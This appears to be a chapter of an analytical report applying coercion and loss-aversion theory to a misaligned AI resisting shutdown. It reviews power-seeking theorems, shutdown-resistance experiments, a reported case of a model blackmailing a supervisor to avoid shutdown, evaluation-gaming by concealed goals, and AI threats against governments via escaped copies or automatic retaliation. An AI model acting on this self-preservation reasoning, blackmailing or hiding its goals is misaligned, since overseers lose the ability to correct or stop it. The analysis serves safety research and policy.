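In experiments, researchers can control what people have at stake. In the best-known demonstration that people resist losses, reported in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect* (1990), Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler divided 77 students at random into three groups. Sellers received a coffee mug and named the lowest price they would accept for it. Choosers, who had no mug, said at each price whether they would rather receive a mug or the money. Buyers could spend their own money on a mug. The median value placed on a mug was $7.12 for sellers, $3.12 for choosers and $2.87 for buyers.

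Sellers and choosers would both go home with either a mug or some money, yet sellers valued the mug more than twice as highly, apparently because they saw themselves as giving it up. A target told to undo something, such as by handing back a province, resembles the sellers, while one told to stop something, such as an attack, resembles the choosers.

The ratio seems fairly typical. Alexander Brown and colleagues (2024) reviewed 607 estimates from 150 articles and found that people on average give losses about 1.96 times as much weight as equal gains.

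We can add this to the earlier formula by counting every loss twice. Suppose that the extra harm a target expects from refusing is worth 50, and the coercer offers an inducement worth 20. Without loss aversion, the target would accept any demand that costs it less than 70. With loss aversion, the result depends on the type of demand:

- If the target must give up something it has, it counts both that loss and the punishment double, but the inducement only once. It complies if 2V < 100 + 20, so V must be below 60.
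- If the target must only forgo a gain, it counts the punishment double and the gain once. It complies if V < 100 + 20, so V can be as high as 120.

On these assumptions, a coercer can obtain twice as much by asking the target to stop as by asking it to undo what it has done. Loss aversion also makes inducements less effective when the target is asked to undo something, because a benefit of 20 makes up for a loss of only 10. The calculation depends on what the target already regards as its own. North Vietnam's leaders in 1965 may have seen victory in the South as almost theirs already, in which case even a demand to stop would have felt like a loss.

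People also take more risks to avoid losses. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Kahneman (1981), participants chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the safe option was described as saving 200 people, 72 per cent chose it over a gamble, but only 22 per cent did when it was described in terms of the 400 who would die. A target of coercion often faces a similar choice, because compliance brings a certain loss while refusal is a gamble that may bring none.

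Levy therefore expects coercive diplomacy to work better against a government trying to improve its position than against one trying to stop a decline. A leader who looks like an aggressor may be trying to stop a decline if he wants a foreign success to recover popularity lost at home. The same may be true of a state that expects the balance of power to shift against it, as Japan did in 1941.

The historical record is broadly consistent with loss aversion. Two studies cited by Sechser found that deterrence, which requires an opponent to forgo something, succeeded in 59 and 50 per cent of cases where one state tried to protect another. Sechser found a lower rate, 41.4 per cent, for threats that require the target to change something. He considers the comparison tentative because governments may use the two kinds of threat in different circumstances. Loss aversion is also not the only possible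 cause of the difference, since giving in to a demand is more humiliating than refraining from an action and may encourage the coercer to demand more.

Experiments also support the idea that humiliation can lead a target to resist. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A player who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, but in most experiments people reject offers of less than a fifth of the total about half the time. The bargaining models of coercion grew out of this game, but they leave out the possibility that a real target might refuse out of anger.

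Uncertainty may work in the coercer's favour. George and Richard Smoke's study of deterrence found that governments rarely issued a challenge unless they believed they could calculate and control the risks. Economic experiments show that people prefer a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds, even when the average chance of winning is the same. Levy considers it plausible that leaders are less likely to defy a threat when they cannot calculate the danger than when they know it is high. Japan's leaders, for example, attacked even though they knew the odds were poor.

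### Does resolve come from the stakes or the person?

Joshua Kertzer's *Resolve in International Politics* (2016) examines why some people continue to support a conflict despite heavy losses while others want to abandon it. Kertzer combined laboratory and survey experiments with a study of great-power military interventions between 1946 and 2003. He concludes that resolve depends on both the situation and the person. People respond to the stakes and to the losses from fighting, but the same losses reduce some people's resolve more than others'. Differences in patience, attitude to risk, self-control and concern for honour help to explain why.

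This is a problem for any theory that treats motivation as a property of the dispute, because a researcher who knows the stakes perfectly will still predict some decisions wrongly. It is less of a problem for George, who advised coercers to study the particular opponent.

An asymmetry of motivation helps the coercer only if the target perceives it, so it matters how people judge an opponent's resolve. Cebul writes that most research on coercion emphasises the coercer's power and reputation for resolve. Kertzer, Jonathan Renshon and Keren Yarhi-Milo tested a wider range of clues in *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* They showed Americans pairs of countries in a dispute, randomly varied many features of each country, and asked which was more likely to stand firm. The random variation let them separate the effect of a country's stakes from that of its strength or past behaviour, which historians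 can seldom do.

The participants paid attention to military capabilities, stakes, signals and past actions. This is direct evidence that people use an opponent's apparent interests to estimate its resolve, as George assumed. But because they also weigh other factors, a coercer that cares more could still fail to convince a target that considers it weak or remembers its earlier retreats. The participants also thought democracies were less resolved than autocracies. If foreign leaders share this belief, a democracy may have to care considerably more than its opponent before the opponent notices the difference.

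Ordinary people answering questions about imaginary countries are not leaders in a crisis. To address part of this problem, the same three researchers ran an experiment with current and former members of the Israeli parliament, many of whom had first-hand experience of security decisions. Public commitments and military mobilisation both made these politicians think an opponent more resolved, as they had with the public. The politicians' responses still varied with their general views on foreign policy, so the same signal can convince one leader but not another.

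Kertzer later compared 162 pairs of results from experiments that gave political elites and the public the same treatment. He concluded that scholars had exaggerated the differences between the two groups. It is therefore reasonable to expect leaders to dislike losses and to look for signs of an opponent's stakes, but not to assume that these effects are the same size in a war as in a laboratory. No experiment can put a participant's country or life at risk, and leaders usually decide with advisers over days or weeks, using secret reports about an opponent who is trying to mislead them.

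## How strongly a misaligned AI would resist being shut down

Applying the motivation thesis to a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, requires estimating what the AI would lose by complying. If the demand is that it accept shutdown, V in the earlier formula is how much better running would serve the AI's own goals than stopping would. Historians estimate a government's V from cabinet minutes and speeches. For an AI, researchers have relied on a theoretical argument about goals and on experiments with existing models.

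### Why almost any goal might be a reason to avoid shutdown

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who popularized the argument, illustrates it with a chess robot in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). A robot whose goal is to play good chess can't play while it is off, so it should try to stay on. It needs only a goal and the ability to predict that shutdown would get in the way, not a fear of death.

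In *Paper on the Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) called tendencies such as self-preservation "drives", meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests an inner urge like hunger. People file tax returns to stay out of trouble, for example, and nobody would call that a drive. Bostrom writes in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that some AIs may not value survival for its own sake, but would still often have a reason to survive so that they could achieve what they do value.

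The argument has four steps:

1. The AI has goals and chooses actions that it expects to promote them.
2. The goals extend into the future, and the AI can do more for them while it is running.
3. The AI therefore has a reason to avoid shutdown, almost regardless of what the goals are.
4. This reason outweighs its other reasons, so it resists.

The philosopher Adam Bales doubts that we can assume AI systems maximise goals. A system might have many habits and skills without any overall aim that shutdown would frustrate.

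Step 2 fails for some goals, as Bostrom's wording allows. He writes about goals that extend "some way into the future" and about AIs that could later help achieve them. An AI has little reason to be running tomorrow if its goal ends with today's task or if others will achieve its goal anyway.

The move from step 3 to step 4 has attracted the most criticism. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Likewise, an AI might have a reason to avoid shutdown but have other goals that outweigh it. Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, has argued that we cannot show that an AI would seek power in any troubling sense unless we assume more about what it wants.

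In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad adds that people who worry about human extinction need a stronger conclusion than step 4. They have to show that an AI would resist shutdown even when its continued operation would lead to a catastrophe that would set back many of the goals it might have.

Assuming that the AI is misaligned answers only part of this criticism. Thorstad observes that an AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but hardly dangerous. To be dangerous, the AI has to be severely misaligned. It might, for instance, give far too little weight to harming people, or value some other goal so highly that the harm seems worth it.

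Small failures of this kind are easy to find. Researchers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys for their own sake and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that such examples often involve very simple systems, and that language models understand instructions much better. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked if it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The refusal is good evidence that the model recognises the problem, but weaker evidence of what a system would do if it could act on such a plan.

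### What the theorems add

Alexander Turner and colleagues put the argument into mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). Their agent moves among a finite number of states, each with a reward, and follows the policy that earns the most reward over time. Shutdown is a state it can never leave. To find how often avoiding shutdown is best, they shuffle a set of rewards among the states.

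As a simplified example, suppose a patient agent will eventually settle in one of ten states. One is shutdown, and the agent can reach the other nine only by continuing to run. If we assign ten different rewards to the states in every possible order, shutdown gets the highest reward in a tenth of the orderings. In the rest, the agent does better by continuing to run. With 99 other states, shutdown gets the highest reward in one ordering in a hundred.

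Turner and colleagues caution that their results do not prove that superintelligent AIs will seek power. The main difficulty is that the share of possible reward functions that favor seeking power is not the probability that an AI will seek it, because developers do not choose reward functions at random. Thorstad gives the example of a man who sees an old lady trying to cross the street. He could rob, blackmail or murder her, but the number of bad options hardly affects the chance that he will help her across.

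Thorstad also proposes replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Developers could then keep an AI from causing harm by telling it about Dreamland. If this seems absurd because an intelligent AI would see that counting sheep forever is much like being off, then the number of states is a poor guide to what an AI would do.

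Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extended the theorem to agents that learn their goals in training. They assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have produced the best performance in training. Thorstad considers this implausible. The assumption implies that someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes is as likely to steal an albino snake as to leave it alone. Current models generalize from training much better than that, though not perfectly.

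*The Veto Variable* (2026) relies on these theorems but accepts that nobody knows whether today's leading models represent shutdown as a loss. It also notes Turner's own argument that reward is not what trained systems optimise. An AI could still resist shutdown, but how strongly depends on its training, which the theorems largely leave out.

Turner and colleagues count the reward functions that favour staying on, but this count is little evidence of how strongly an AI would resist shutdown. A function for which shutdown is slightly worse than the best alternative counts the same as one for which it is a disaster. Estimating V requires knowing how much worse shutdown is than the best alternative.

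### The shutdown button

A theorem in the philosopher Elliott Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) concerns an agent that knows someone may press a button that shuts it down. The agent can leave the button alone or make a press more or less likely. Thornley assumes that the agent has consistent preferences, plans ahead and cares only about the results of tampering with the button. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers to keep running will reliably try to prevent the press, while one that prefers shutdown will try to cause it.

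A small calculation shows what this implies about strength. Let running be worth U to the agent and shutdown S. The chance of a press is g if the agent does nothing and f if it interferes. Interfering then gains it

(g − f)(U − S)

With g = 0.5, f = 0.1, U = 10 and S = 4, the gain is 2.4. If S is 9.9, the gain is 0.04. Thornley's agent interferes in both cases because it faces no penalty for interfering. If it faced a penalty of 1, perhaps because people might notice and retaliate, it would interfere only in the first case. The theorem is therefore compatible with very weak resistance. U − S corresponds to V here, and a threat of punishment works by raising the penalty for interfering.

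Thorstad objects that Thornley's agent has not been asked to shut down. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than not eat it, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down can change an AI's preferences in the same way. An AI that respects people's wishes has a new reason to comply, and one that cares about consequences has learned that people expect trouble if it keeps running.

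In the example with S = 4, suppose a request convinces the AI that there is a 10 per cent chance that continuing will cause a disaster, which it values at −100. The expected value of running drops from 10 to −1, so the AI now prefers shutdown. But an AI indifferent to the disaster still values running at 10. The request helps only if the AI shares at least some of the requesters' concerns.

Thornley argues that it would be hard to create AIs that always do what we want. Thorstad accepts that an AI may sometimes disobey, but considers this very different from ignoring an emphatic warning of catastrophe. His dog does not always obey, he writes, "but he will not eat me." This is a fair reply to anyone who infers catastrophe from ordinary disobedience, but it is less reassuring about an AI we already know to be severely misaligned.

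### What would make the motivation weak or strong

An AI that wants only to finish its current task loses at most the rest of that task by being shut down. If it has an hour's work left on a report, V is the value of that hour's work. An AI that wants to keep a company profitable for decades would lose far more, even if the two systems were equally capable.

V is also small when a goal is nearly satisfied. If the AI expects a 98 per cent chance that its goal will be met even if it is shut down, staying on can add at most two percentage points to that chance. The AI may still want that gain, but a modest risk or punishment should outweigh it.

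The AI's chance of winning matters too. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considers AIs that could plausibly, but not confidently, threaten humanity. Such an AI has less reason to start a conflict because it is less likely to win. Shulman thinks its choice depends mainly on whether it expects more value from cooperating or from fighting.

Aversion to risk can strengthen this effect. Suppose an AI can achieve 25 units of its goal by cooperating, or fight for a 40 per cent chance of 100 units and otherwise get nothing. Fighting brings 40 units on average, so an AI that cares only about the average will fight. But suppose each additional unit matters less to the AI than the one before, and it values an outcome at the square root of the number of units. Cooperating is then worth 5 to it and fighting only 4, so it will cooperate.

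An AI's caution helps the coercer only if the AI keeps something by complying. If complying means deletion and leaves the AI with nothing, even a very cautious AI would do better to gamble on resisting. Japan's leaders made a similar calculation in 1941 when they judged that compliance would ruin them anyway.

A misaligned AI may still get some of what it wants if developers pause or replace it. If it expects them to restart it unchanged after a pause, it loses only time. It loses more if its goal has a deadline or if it expects developers to alter its goals during the pause.

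It is less clear how strongly an AI would resist being replaced, because replacement ends the individual system. Bostrom argues that preserving its goals may matter more to an AI than its own survival. Unlike a person, software can make exact copies of itself and move between machines, so the survival of a particular copy may matter little.

LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes an exception to self-preservation in which a weaker AI may accept its own destruction to benefit a stronger one with the same goals. Retraining could be a greater loss to an AI than deletion, because the AI would keep running with altered goals and might work against what it had valued before.

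Developers may also try to train away an AI's motivation to resist shutdown. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), whose work Thorstad describes, trained agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. The agents collected coins in a simple grid and could press a button to extend the run. The researchers rewarded them for varying the length of their runs while collecting as many coins as possible at each length. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

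Thorstad objects that this makes an AI less useful. The agent chooses a longer run no more often than a short one, even if the longer run would yield a thousand more coins. Many useful tasks require a system to keep itself working, so developers may be reluctant to accept this loss. Results from an agent collecting coins on a grid also may not carry over to a system that can plan for months.

### Two AIs facing the same shutdown

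In this example, developers are about to delete two equally capable AIs, each of which expects to achieve 80 units of its goal if it keeps running. The developers will replace the first with a model that has different goals, so the first AI would lose all 80 units. The second expects a successor that shares its goal and will achieve 75 units. Resistance has a 40 per cent chance of preventing the shutdown and subtracts 10 units from the AI's outcome whether or not it works. The table adds two variations, and all the numbers are invented.

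| What follows shutdown | Expected units after shutdown | Loss from shutdown | Expected gain from resisting | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A successor with different goals | 0 | 80 | 32 | resists |
| A successor with the same goal | 75 | 5 | 2 | accepts |
| An even chance of either successor | 37.5 | 42.5 | 17 | resists |
| A pause, with a 90 per cent chance of an unchanged restart worth 78 | 70.2 | 9.8 | 3.9 | accepts |

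The two AIs have the same abilities and final goal, and they face the same demand from people. They differ only in what they expect to happen next. If the AI is unsure of its successor's goals, it accepts shutdown only when it thinks the successor is more than about 73 per cent likely to share its goal. If the successor would achieve 85 units, the AI would prefer to be replaced.

An AI that accepts shutdown is not necessarily aligned, since it may expect its successor to pursue the same unwanted goal. This is most likely when the developers have not noticed the misalignment or wrongly believe they have removed it. Developers who replace a system because of its goals will try to give the successor different ones, which gives the system more reason to resist.

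### Models facing replacement

Current models that resist shutdown in experiments may do so for several reasons. A model may be acting out a kind of story found in its training data, following an instruction to finish a task that conflicts with the instruction to stop, or pursuing a stable aim that shutdown would frustrate. Only resistance that comes from a stable aim would show how strongly the model is motivated. Such an aim should persist when experimenters change the story or clarify the instructions, and the model should be willing to give something up for it.

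In the best-known experiment, conducted in 2025, Anthropic gave its model Claude 4 access to fictional company emails. The model could infer from them that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Thorstad recounts that Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. In this report's terms, the blackmail was an attempt at deterrence, since the supervisor had not yet acted.

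Anthropic then tested other companies' models too. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints part of its report on this "agentic misalignment". Models from every major provider tested showed at least some willingness to do harm, including blackmail and corporate espionage, when they had enough autonomy and met obstacles to their goals. Anthropic attributed this to deliberate strategic reasoning rather than confusion, and said it knew of no such case in real use at the time.

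The experiment shows that models can recognise a threat to their operation and find leverage against it, but it is weaker evidence that they have a stable aim. The emails presented the model with an imminent shutdown, a deadline and a compromising secret all at once, much as a thriller would, so a model might make the same threat by continuing the story in a familiar way. The scenario also tested only a response to an imminent action. Anthropic pointed out that a model might instead act early against people who posed a threat that was not yet imminent, which would be better evidence of a stable aim.

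In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues found that some leading models often resisted being shut down in the middle of a task. Researchers at Google DeepMind attributed this to ambiguous instructions, because clearer ones eliminated the resistance in three leading models. According to Thorstad, the resistance also disappeared when the researchers told the models that they would be wiped out and replaced by a more capable system.

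That second result is hard to reconcile with a strong wish to survive, because a model with that wish should have resisted more when told it would be permanently deleted. The result does not rule out a strong interest in the task, because a model that cared only about the task might, like the second AI in the table, be content to hand it to a more capable successor.

### Simulated nuclear crises

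Other experiments test how models respond to threats in role-play. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash act as leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war.

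Threats seldom made the other side back down. Opponents reduced their level of violence after 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and after 18 per cent of those that reached the level of tactical nuclear use. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to surrender. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting line, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices.

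The models' behavior may reflect the rules of the game rather than the extreme motivation we might infer if human governments behaved this way. The side that escalated further on a given turn gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so a concession would usually have lost ground. The simulation also had little of what makes compromise attractive to a real government, such as avoiding actual deaths. Payne suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than capitulation, or that the models may treat any concession as disastrous for their reputation.

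Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. It was restrained and lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline, but won six of eight with one. Its median peak escalation rose from 175 to 900 on a scale that ended at 1,000, the level of strategic nuclear war. It reached 1,000 twice, but both times it had chosen a lower level and a simulated accident raised it.

This resembles Japan's decision in 1941 more than Khrushchev's in 1962. When a player expected to lose, time pressure led it to take greater risks, because the rules gave it no acceptable way out. However, the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so Payne could not completely separate their effect from that of other scenario details.

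In the games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 had more nuclear weapons than its opponents, but they learned from its behaviour to expect that it would not use them, and they escalated. Its later willingness to use them surprised its opponents. As in the human cases, greater strength helped little when the other side doubted that it would be used.

None of this shows that the models cared about the outcome. They were defending fictional countries, and nobody threatened the models themselves. Payne's instructions described one leader as anxious to project strength and the other as unpredictable and tolerant of risk. Some scenarios told the aggressor that "this opportunity may not come again", and Claude cited that line as a reason to press its advantage, which looks more like following the scenario it was given than pursuing an aim of its own.

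One worry is that the models were following scripts. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style, so the instructions clearly did not determine everything. But the models could differ in style without having a stake in the outcome, just as two actors can play the same part very differently.

The models' written reasoning is not conclusive evidence either. In games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 often accurately described how its opponents were exploiting its restraint, but still remained restrained. It wrote that its awareness was "not yet translating into strong corrective mechanisms." If a model's actions can differ this much from its stated reasoning, the strategic reasoning that Anthropic found in its blackmail experiment is also uncertain evidence of what caused the behaviour.

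What would stop an AI from resisting shutdown depends on why it resists. A threatening email does the same harm whether the system sends it as part of a story or to protect a goal. But clearer instructions may stop a confused system, and a different framing may stop one that is playing a role. Threats and inducements suit a system with a stable aim, but a threat could make a role-playing system behave worse by giving it a more dramatic part.

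The 1971 book judged how much a government cared by what it was prepared to lose or risk, and experimenters could apply the same measure to a model. They could set up tests in which resisting shutdown reduces the model's success at its task, then vary whether a successor would finish that task. A model that cares about the task should sacrifice much less to avoid shutdown when a successor will finish it. This pattern would be good evidence of a stable aim only if it held across many tasks and wordings. *ShutdownMod* (2026) may make such comparisons easier, since it can turn any record of an AI's steps through a task into a shutdown test.

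## How an AI and a government would compare

An AI that threatens harm if anyone shuts it down is attempting deterrence, because the shutdown has not happened yet. If its developers have already switched it off and a surviving copy threatens harm unless they restart it, the copy is attempting compellence. An AI that uses threats to demand something new, such as control of a power grid or a veto over its own retraining, is attempting blackmail in George's sense. Even if the AI could do the same harm in all three situations, blackmail should meet more resistance than deterrence, because the government would have to hand something over rather than only hold back.

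Both sides could see themselves as defending the status quo. The AI is already running, and its developers already have a legal right to turn it off, so each side would see giving in as a loss.

A government that orders an AI to submit is coercing it only if the government needs the AI's cooperation. If engineers can cut the power, the AI has no decision to make. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, sort AI systems into three groups by their power. Low-power systems such as GPT-4 pose no strategic problem, because their owners can turn them off at once. High-power systems could reliably overpower humanity and may not need to bargain. A wide range of moderately powerful systems in between might escape human control but would run a serious risk in a conflict. Coercive diplomacy is relevant mainly to this middle group.

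A government's demands on an AI fit George's types fairly well. An order to halt an operation is Type A, and an order to give back control of hacked systems is Type B. An order to submit to deletion or to retraining with new goals resembles Type C because it would remove the decision-maker. This may be even harder for an AI to accept than losing power is for a general, who can go into exile.

### What a government would have at stake

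The closest evidence about how governments would see such a crisis comes from role-play. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that RAND, an American research organisation, began running in spring 2025. Participants played the president's senior national security advisers. They first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were now spreading worldwide and taking over factories.

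Lives are the most obvious stake in a crisis like this. Control of territory is another, because an AI that runs a country's factories and water supply can make decisions the state normally makes. A government would also worry that if one AI wins concessions by threatening a blackout, other AIs, and people who control AIs, may make the same threat.

The government would also have to consider that a concession might strengthen the AI. Suppose a government has an 80 per cent chance of winning a conflict over something it values at 100, and that fighting would bring it losses of 20. Fighting is then worth 60, so the government should prefer any lasting settlement that leaves it with more than 60. But suppose the AI's growth will reduce the government's chance of winning to 40 per cent within a year. Fighting will then be worth only 20, and the AI could demand a new settlement that leaves the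 government with little more than that. A government that expects this has a reason to fight now, even if both sides would prefer a settlement that lasted.

Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that such power shifts would be an especially serious problem between people and AIs, because AI capabilities can jump suddenly and an AI might improve itself. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), people may fear that AI will gain the upper hand while the AI expects them to try to shut it down. Both may then have an incentive to strike first, even if they would rather cooperate.

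### Why it might hesitate

A government with so much at stake might still be slow to act. In the RAND exercises, participants thought the United States had little ability to shut down compromised vehicles, robots and infrastructure. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable, or how much their own emergency measures would damage the economy. The government would need information from the companies that owned the networks, and help from manufacturers, some of them abroad. Many participants also pointed out that most experts on AI work in the private sector.

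Participants' preferred response depended heavily on who they thought had carried out the attack. If it was China, they wanted to respond assertively and pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. They considered these responses incompatible, so an AI that concealed its role might keep governments divided for some time.

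*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) explores three measures with global reach that the United States could in theory take alone and at short notice: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which damages electronics; a shutdown of the global internet; and the release of specialised AI tools against the rogue system. The pulse and the internet shutdown would also hurt the people they were meant to protect. A country that depends more on AI services and networks would suffer more from carrying out its own threat.

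Companies and governments may also want different things. Salib and Goldstein point out that a company gets the benefit of replacing a misaligned AI, while most of the risk of retaliation falls on everyone else. Elected leaders have a further reason to delay, because a blackout would happen while they were in office but the consequences of a concession might fall on their successors. This is an inference from how politicians often behave, and RAND's participants did not face an election.

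However, a government that waits until the danger is beyond dispute will be more motivated to act but less able to do so. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades warning signs by severity. The second level covers isolated incidents. By the fourth, there is measurable harm and evidence that the AI is concealing its strategy. By the fifth, the means of control have failed and few options for containment remain.

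The RAND exercises provide little evidence of how a government would respond to an actual ultimatum, though they provide better evidence of what officials would want to know. The rogue agents in the scenario never communicated, so nobody had to decide whether to accept a demand. Each exercise lasted two hours, and current or former government officials filled only 17 of the 50 places.

Voluntary decisions by governments and companies are weak evidence too. In March 2023, many AI researchers signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. *Against Coercion* (2026) notes that no such pause happened and that industry leaders justify rapid development by its promised scientific and economic benefits. This suggests that developers would give up a lot by stopping, but the letter concerned a future danger, not an attack in progress.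 Companies also switch off models by choice. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, according to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. A company that pauses or retires a model when nobody is threatening it can choose the moment and keep its other models running, so its choice does not show whether it would resist or give in under coercion.

### Rating the two sides

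The table applies George's four most important conditions and splits clear terms of settlement into a clear demand and believable assurances. It assumes a moderately powerful and severely misaligned AI that has long-term goals and some copies outside its developers' control. Each rating shows how much the condition favours the side making the threat.

| Condition | AI threatens harm to prevent its shutdown | Government threatens force unless the AI accepts deletion | Basis |
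|---|---|---|---|
| Target believes the coercer cares more | mixed | poor | inference from theories about goals |
| Clear demand | good | mixed | inference, partly from the RAND exercises |
| Target feels urgency | poor, but hardly needed | mixed | inference |
| Target fears escalation | good | poor | RAND exercises for governments, inference for AIs |
| Settlement terms with assurance | poor | poor | inference from theories of bargaining |

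These ratings are judgments rather than findings. The RAND exercises support the claims about what would worry a government, but all the claims about the AI depend on assumptions about its goals.

The AI's motivation gets only a mixed rating because the government may not perceive it. An AI that expects deletion may well care intensely, but the government might think the AI is bluffing or following a script. The government would also care a great deal once it believed lives were at risk.

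An AI's demand to be left running is clear. A government's order that the AI accept deletion may be worded just as clearly, but RAND's participants could not say which systems they would need to shut down. If nobody knows how many copies of the AI exist, the government cannot tell when the AI has complied.

An AI attempting deterrence does not need a deadline, because the government complies by doing nothing. But without a deadline, the government can use the time to prepare an attack. A government that orders an AI to submit needs a deadline, particularly if the AI grows stronger while it stalls. Yet the deadline may instead persuade the AI to strike first, as Japan did in 1941.

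Assurances would be weak on both sides. The AI could promise to make no further demands, but nobody could be sure it would keep the promise, and the AI could not be sure that people would leave it alone after it gave up its means of defence.

An AI's threat to retaliate after shutdown also has an unusual credibility problem, because a deleted AI cannot punish anyone. It would have to rely on surviving copies or on a program that attacks automatically. Surviving copies might decide that revenge did nothing for their goal. An automatic program would be more credible, since the attack would not depend on a later decision. But it could go off by mistake, which would give the government a reason to find and disable it rather than negotiate.

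### Three demands

The balance of motivation depends heavily on what each side demands. Suppose an AI expects to achieve 80 units of its goal if it keeps running. If it refuses a demand, it has a 60 per cent chance of losing the conflict that follows, and the government then deletes it. It therefore loses 48 units on average by refusing. If it instead accepts a one-month pause and restarts unchanged, it loses 5 units. These numbers are invented, and for simplicity they leave out any damage the AI suffers in a conflict it wins.

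| Government's demand | AI's expected loss if it complies | AI's expected loss if it refuses | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pause, with a certain restart | 5 | 48 | complies |
| A pause, with a 50 per cent chance of deletion | 42.5 | 48 | complies |
| A pause, with an 80 per cent chance of deletion | 65 | 48 | refuses |
| Permanent deletion | 80 | 48 | refuses |
| Permanent deletion, with an inducement worth 35 | 45 | 48 | complies |

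A government is in a relatively strong position when it demands only a temporary pause. The AI has little to lose from pausing and much to lose from a fight, so it complies unless it thinks the chance of being deleted or retrained with different goals is above about 57 per cent. A government that wants a pause therefore gains more by convincing the AI that it will be restarted unchanged than by threatening more harm. But the government may not want to promise this if the pause is meant to find out whether the AI needs changing.

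A demand that the AI accept permanent deletion reverses the balance of motivation, because the AI would lose everything by complying and the government cannot threaten it with anything worse. Salib and Goldstein make the same argument about legal penalties. If an AI already expects its owner to turn it off, the threat of a fine or other punishment from a court gives it no extra reason to behave well.

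A stronger threat can still help by making resistance less likely to succeed. If the AI's chance of losing the conflict rises to 90 per cent, its expected loss from refusing is 72 units, and an inducement worth slightly more than 8 would be enough. The same logic applied in Haiti, where the officers faced almost certain defeat and accepted exile.

When an AI demands lasting control, the government is the target of coercion. Suppose the government would lose 100 units of value, by its own valuation, if it gave the AI permanent control of key infrastructure. The AI threatens an attack that would destroy 40 units, and the government thinks the attack is 80 per cent likely if it refuses. The expected loss from refusing is only 32 units, so the government refuses. Haun's finding that weak states usually resist demands that endanger their survival is consistent with this, though he studied demands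 made by other states.

The same threat might persuade the government to postpone a shutdown for a month, if its loss from the delay were only 10. But if the government sees a 30 per cent chance that the AI will use that month to gain lasting control, its expected loss from agreeing rises to 37, and it refuses this smaller demand too. How much the government will concede thus depends on what it thinks the AI will be able to do next.

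A large enough threat could still make a government give up control. If an attack would do 150 units of damage and had an 80 percent chance of following a refusal, the expected damage from refusing would be 120. But an AI that wants to run the power grid for decades has a reason not to destroy it, which makes a threat to do so less believable. An AI that does not need the infrastructure, or can rebuild it quickly, would be more dangerous.

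### Where the analogy with states fails

George's advice to study the particular opponent is hard to follow when the opponent is an AI, because its internal workings are difficult to interpret. Goldstein expects information failures to be a major cause of conflict. He argues that people find it hard to measure what AIs can do, and that AIs and people may draw different conclusions from the same information.

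An AI might also hide what it wants. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments indicating that models can conceal misaligned goals by appearing aligned only during safety evaluations. States misrepresent their motives too, but spies, defectors and decades of history provide some check on them. Developers can instead run the same model thousands of times, vary one fact and see how its behaviour changes, which no government could do with Saddam Hussein. This method works less well if the model recognises the tests, and developers can't use it on copies that have escaped.

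Developers can change an AI's motivation by retraining it, whereas a government can only try to influence what a foreign leader wants. Successful retraining may make coercion unnecessary, but if it works only partly, the developers may think they have removed the AI's reason to resist when they have only taught it to hide that reason.

Copies of an AI complicate both threats and agreements. The AI may lose little if one copy is deleted. Salib and Goldstein think identical copies with the same goals could act as a single decision-maker if they could coordinate, but copies that people have retrained differently might not keep each other's promises. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends better protection for model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. This would make it harder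 for outsiders to steal a model and could also make it harder for an AI to put copies beyond the government's reach.

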